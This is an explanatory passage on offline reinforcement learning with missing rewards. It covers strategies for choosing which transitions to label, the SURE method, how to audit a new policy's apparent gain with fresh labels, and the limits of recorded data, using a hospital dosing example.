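Staying within the data is useful when the data contain only acceptable behaviour. To try to achieve this on 16 simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that broke a safety rule and trained ATAC on the rest. The resulting policy met the benchmark's safety standard on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best existing safety algorithm on each task. On the four tasks that involve moving in circles, however, ATAC exceeded the safety limit about three to six times over. Deleting unsafe steps doesn't guarantee that the remaining data include a safe way to do the task.

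The same tendency can preserve unwanted behaviour. Suppose a hospital's doctors have always given older patients low doses of a drug, and higher doses would help them. The records contain no high doses for these patients, so a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will recommend low doses whether the rewards are right, wrong or missing. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce social biases in this way, including biases of race and gender, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them. To correct the dosing recommendation, the hospital would need records of older patients who received higher doses.

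## Do the labels cover the states that a better policy visits?

When a new policy replaces an old one, a label error matters only on transitions that the two policies make at different rates, and a dataset may contain very few of these. Suppose a million recorded transitions include 100 at a fork where the old policy goes left and the new one goes right, and the two routes join again a step later. If a lab labels 1% of the transitions at random, only one of its 10,000 labels will fall at the fork on average, and there is a 37% chance that none will. Labelling the whole fork would take only 100 labels. If a lab can still collect labels, by paying annotators or reading patients' charts, its choice of which transitions to label therefore matters a great deal.

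### Choosing states without a reward model

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari and colleagues started from datasets with no rewards, chose a share of the distinct states, and revealed the true reward of every transition that began in one of them. They gave every other transition a reward of zero, as in UDS, and trained no reward model.

They compared several rules for choosing the states. Uniform choice gives every distinct state the same chance. Visitation sampling favours states that appear often in the data. Guided sampling begins the same way, then shifts towards states that lead directly to the state with the highest current value. They also searched for the best possible set of states, using an evaluator that runs each candidate policy and measures its true return.

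One of their tasks has two small rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room. The table gives the average return.

| States labelled | Uniform | Visitation | Guided | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

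Visitation sampling probably did badly because the recordings seldom reached the cells next to the goal. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the failure to the doorway, which is easy to miss because it is rare in the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the doorway's true reward is zero and an unlabelled doorway also gets zero, so labelling it changes nothing. Only labels on rewarded steps can help. If the robot can enter the goal from two neighbouring cells, a uniform choice of half the cells includes at least one of them 75% of the time. For the five rows of the table, the same calculation gives 19%, 51%, 75%, 91% and 99%, close to the returns in the uniform column.

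It did much better than uniform choice in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, where rewarded states are common in the data. With about 15% of the states labelled, the states it chose contained six times as much total reward as those chosen uniformly.

In CliffWalk, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100. Unlabelled states get a reward of zero, which is higher than any real reward, so an unlabelled fall seems to carry no penalty. Labelling 30% of the states, chosen uniformly at random, led to an average return of −1,275. When the team instead sampled from the states that the current policy visits, a policy that kept walking off the cliff soon got a label there, and the return was −93.

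The best sets of states tended to include states along high-return routes, traps and other penalties early on, and, where actions have random effects, nearby states from which the agent could get back on course. On the small tasks, repeatedly adding the one state that raised the true return most did as well as exhaustive search. But a lab that could measure the true return of so many policies would hardly need labels to choose among them. The result therefore shows how few labels can be enough, but not how an offline lab could find them.

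### Uncertainty times reachability

Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, fit a reward model to the acquired labels using the PDS procedure, which lowers predicted rewards where the model is uncertain. Their bound on the learned policy's shortfall, given earlier, adds the offline algorithm's own error to a term that grows with the reward model's uncertainty, u, along the best policy's path. The recorded transitions determine the first term, so labels can reduce only the second, and only if they lower u in the states the best policy visits.

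In the linear theory, u depends on which transitions have labels and not on what those labels turn out to be. A lab can therefore calculate how much a label would reduce uncertainty before paying for it. It can't calculate where the best policy goes, because that depends on the missing rewards. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE (Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction), uses the current policy to make a guess:

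1. Label 64 transitions at random, then train a reward model and a policy.
2. Take the few dozen transitions with the highest estimated values as targets.
3. For each unlabelled transition, estimate how much the current policy would go on to visit situations like the targets.
4. Label the 64 transitions with the highest scores, retrain everything and repeat from step 2.

The third step uses successor features, which are the expected discounted sum of the features that a policy encounters after a transition. The score is

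score = (0.1 b + 0.9 h) × u² / (1 + u²)

where h is the transition's share of the total reachability and b is its share of the recorded data. Three invented transitions in a maze show how this works, with h measured relative to the average and b equal to 1.

| Transition | h | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled corridor to the goal | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Unlabelled dead end | 0 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
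| Possible shortcut with few labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

SURE uses both reachability and uncertainty, so it selects the shortcut for labeling. Using reachability alone would add another label in the corridor, where the reward is already known, and using uncertainty alone would add one in the dead end, which no good policy enters.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on small problems where the linear theory holds exactly. With 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achieved with all the rewards, and uniform choice needed 132. A slower rule that calculates each label's exact effect on the average uncertainty also needed 12. Every count they report is 8, 12, 20, 36, 68 or 132, so they seem to have tried only those budgets, and the number of labels SURE and the slower rule need could differ slightly.

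The larger tests used D4RL data and IQL, with 50 runs per method. The table shows the percentage of states each rule had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved with all states labeled.

| Rule | Maze2d-Medium | Maze2d-Large | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Information-directed | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
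| Guided | 1.74% | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Uniform | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

"Uniform" here means drawing transitions at random, so states that appear often in the data get more labels. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, it meant drawing distinct states.

In the mazes, choosing which states to label by uncertainty alone was little better than choosing uniformly, because much of a maze is irrelevant to reaching the goal. On Maze2d-Medium, reachability alone reached 80% of the full-label return with 0.06% of the states labelled, almost matching SURE's 0.05%, but it needed 1.46% to reach 95%. Uncertainty was more useful than reachability on HalfCheetah, where a state has 17 numbers and running well does not require reaching a particular place.

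The information-directed rule chooses the labels that should best distinguish the returns of several promising policies. It performed almost as well as SURE on Maze2d-Medium but hardly better than uniform choice on HalfCheetah, where Zhang and colleagues suggest that its return estimates were less reliable.

On HalfCheetah, SURE's advantage over uniform choice also depends on the target return. To reach 80% of the full-label return, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of the states and uniform choice needed them for 0.36%. That target is easy, because plain imitation on this medium-replay dataset already scored more than 80% as high as IQL with true rewards in Romeo and Bagdanov's table.

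The percentages are small partly because the datasets are large. Maze2d-Medium has about two million transitions, so 0.20% is about 4,000 labels and 2.25% is about 45,000. An annotator who draws reward curves under videos could supply 4,000 labels in an hour, but reading 4,000 patients' charts is a major project. SURE retrains the policy after every 64 labels. On Maze2d-Large, it used about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice but about 30 times fewer labels at the 90% level. The extra computation is worthwhile if labels require people or laboratories.

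### When the value estimates mislead the search

SURE's targets come from a policy trained on very few labels. In a maze where only the goal gives a reward, the targets are arbitrary until a label falls on a rewarded transition, because every label before that is zero. If 1% of the recorded transitions are rewarded, 64 randomly chosen transitions include none of them 53% of the time.

Two parts of the score limit the damage. The 0.1 b term ensures that every unlabelled transition can still be chosen, and u falls wherever labels accumulate. In the invented maze, the dead end already outranks the corridor. If the goal were really in the dead end, SURE would waste some labels in the corridor before moving on to other areas. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the first labels all came from one area and the most valuable new labels lay outside it. Selecting by reachability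 alone kept adding labels near the old ones, while using the full score shifted labelling to the unexplored part.

They also varied the number of random labels at the start from 64 to 400, which only slightly changed the total number of labels needed. This doesn't test a bad start, because a larger random sample is less likely to be misleading. Their theorem on how fast uncertainty falls doesn't settle the question either, because it covers the slower, exact rule with fixed targets, while SURE's targets change every round.

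The same danger appears in learning from preferences. Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that asking people only about behaviour typical of the current policy makes the guidance too local and leads to overestimates. They address this by periodically resetting the reward model and the value network. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, recommend choosing comparisons that explore widely and pair options with moderately different rewards.

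In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems without such corrections, treating the most common of a model's own answers as the right one. Performance improved and then collapsed, because wrong majority answers reinforced themselves. They then replaced some of the wrong answers with true ones. Training still collapsed when they chose which problems to correct at random, but not when they chose the ones where the correction changed the training signal most. Finding these problems exactly requires the true answers, so their practical method predicts which ones they are. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this method came much closer to the performance of training with true answers for all of them.

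### Auditing an apparent gain

Labels can also test a policy that already exists. In the earlier example, the new policy chooses B 60% of the time and C 40%. Its apparent gain over the old policy's 0.55 comes entirely from the reward model's guess of 0.9 for C, so the labels should go to uses of C. Suppose a hospital picks 100 recorded uses of C at random and finds that those patients' outcomes give an average reward of 0.3.

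true return ≈ 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

The apparent gain of 0.17 was a loss of about 0.07. For rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0.3, the standard deviation is at most √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. The standard error is therefore at most 0.05 for C's average and at most 0.02 for the return, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the hospital had spread the 100 labels over all the recordings, only about ten would have been for C. The standard error of the return could then have been 0.06, which is too large to distinguish a loss of 0.07 from no change.

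The number of labels needed depends on how close C's reward is to 0.475, the point at which the two policies are equally good. About 30 labels are enough to put an average of 0.3 two standard errors below that point, but an average of 0.45 could take 1,600.

The audit works only if the hospital finds nearly all of the outcomes it looks for. If 40 of the 100 patients can't be traced and the other 60 average 0.3, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.58, and the hospital can't tell which policy is better. Even ignoring sampling error, it can tell only if no more than 25 patients are untraced.

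The labelled cases also need to include enough of each kind of patient to whom the new policy would give C. Suppose 90% of the recorded uses of C were for mild cases, but the new policy would use it equally often for mild and severe ones. A random sample of 100 recorded uses would contain only about ten severe cases, and the standard error of C's average under the new policy could reach 0.08. Labelling 50 mild and 50 severe cases would bring it back to 0.05 or less.

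The hospital shouldn't check the policy with labels that trained the reward model, either. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) notes that even an estimator designed to correct a reward model's errors can fail to converge to the true value when it uses the model's own training data. The paper develops a correction for one class of rewards, but setting aside fresh labels is simpler. For the same reason, if the hospital adds the 100 labels to the training data and gets another policy that relies on C, it needs new labels to check that policy.

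A biased reward model can still make an audit more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

estimate = average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) on the labelled cases

For C this gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the labelled cases are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is. If the model's predictions are too high by about the same amount for every patient, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. *PERRY* (2025) points out that tasks with many steps need a different method, because a model has to generate both the new policy's trajectories and their returns.

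### When the labels are opinions

When nobody can recover the outcome, the hospital can only ask a doctor what probably happened. If doctors overrate C by 0.2 on average, the audit's estimates are 0.5 for C and 0.56 for the new policy, just above the old one. More opinions from the same doctors would make the wrong answer look more certain.

*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is worth buying opinions from experts or language models about actions that were not taken. It covers one-step decisions, with real rewards recorded for the actions that were taken. The opinions are used only in the reward model, and the real rewards correct that model's average error, so biased opinions make the estimate of a policy's value noisier but not wrong on average.

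Their formulas imply that a few biased opinions can reduce the error even when many would increase it. For example, suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, the reward model has ten real rewards, the reward variance is 0.25, and annotators' opinions vary as much as real outcomes but are 0.2 too high on average. For that action alone, four opinions reduce the error most, and 13 are slightly worse than none. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, spending the budget well reduced the mean squared error by 21% on a simulated clinical task and 11% on an educational one, compared with buying no opinions.

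These results require that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one takes, and that real rewards were recorded for those actions. In the example, C doesn't meet this requirement because it has no real rewards until the audit.

### Checks that need no new labels

Randomly held-out labels usually come from states similar to those the reward model trained on. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains the same problem in mapping, where random test points from clustered measurements lie close to training points and can't show how well a model predicts elsewhere.

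A test can instead hold out whole regions. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) does this with a model that predicts response rates by area, so the training data also excludes a held-out area's neighbours. The gap in error between the two kinds of test measures how much the model depends on nearby examples. A robotics lab could hide every label from one part of a maze or one range of speeds. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the filled-in rewards far from any label.

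Holding out regions can also make a good model look bad. If labels are scattered evenly over the data, most unlabelled transitions have a labelled neighbour, so the test requires more extrapolation than filling in the missing rewards does. The environmental paper recommends matching the test to the predictions that people need. For a new policy, the held-out labels should be about as far from the training labels as the policy's own transitions are. The test still can't include C, which has no labels to hold out. If the model passes, it has extrapolated well over similar distances elsewhere, which is encouraging but weaker evidence about C than 100 labels from C would be.

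Occupancy estimates are better for choosing which transitions to audit than for declaring a policy safe. In a one-step problem they are exact, because the policy itself specifies that it chooses C 40% of the time. In longer tasks, they depend on a model of where actions lead. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) note in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* that evaluation is still difficult when data are limited and the new policy favours states and actions that are rare in them. A lab most needs the estimate in those cases. If a policy spends 5% of its discounted time on unlabelled transitions instead of an estimated 1%, the range of possible returns is five times as wide as the lab believes.

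### Beyond the dataset

The audit of C was possible because the hospital had used C and could go back to the patients. Action D was never recorded, so it has no transitions to label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the best policy depends on a combination of features that is missing from the data, no way of choosing labels can make up for its absence.

Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments on Breakout show how much the recordings matter. They collected datasets from different mixtures of expert and random play, then trained some policies with 15% of the states labelled, chosen by guided sampling, and others with all the rewards.

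| Expert moves in the data | Distinct states | Return, 15% labelled | Return, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,254 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 26,255 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| 100% | 3,535 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

The mixed dataset with 15% of its states labelled led to a far better policy than either of the other datasets did with every reward. Random play visited the most distinct states but led to the worst policies, so the number of distinct states is a poor measure of coverage. But varied data also make the policy more sensitive to wrong rewards, so labelling the states that matter helps more.

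Learning about D requires trying it. A small trial measures the true return directly, without relying on the reward model, the value network or an occupancy estimate, but it can detect only large differences. If each patient's outcome is 0 or 1, each policy needs about 400 patients for a difference of 0.07 to be two standard errors from zero. With 50 on each, the standard error is 0.1, and a loss of 0.07 would usually go undetected. A trial also exposes patients to a policy that may be worse, whereas the audit of C used 100 outcomes that had already happened. It therefore makes sense to audit the recorded actions first and keep the trial for actions like D. The trial's records can then be added to the dataset, where they provide the first labels for D and data on the states it leads to.
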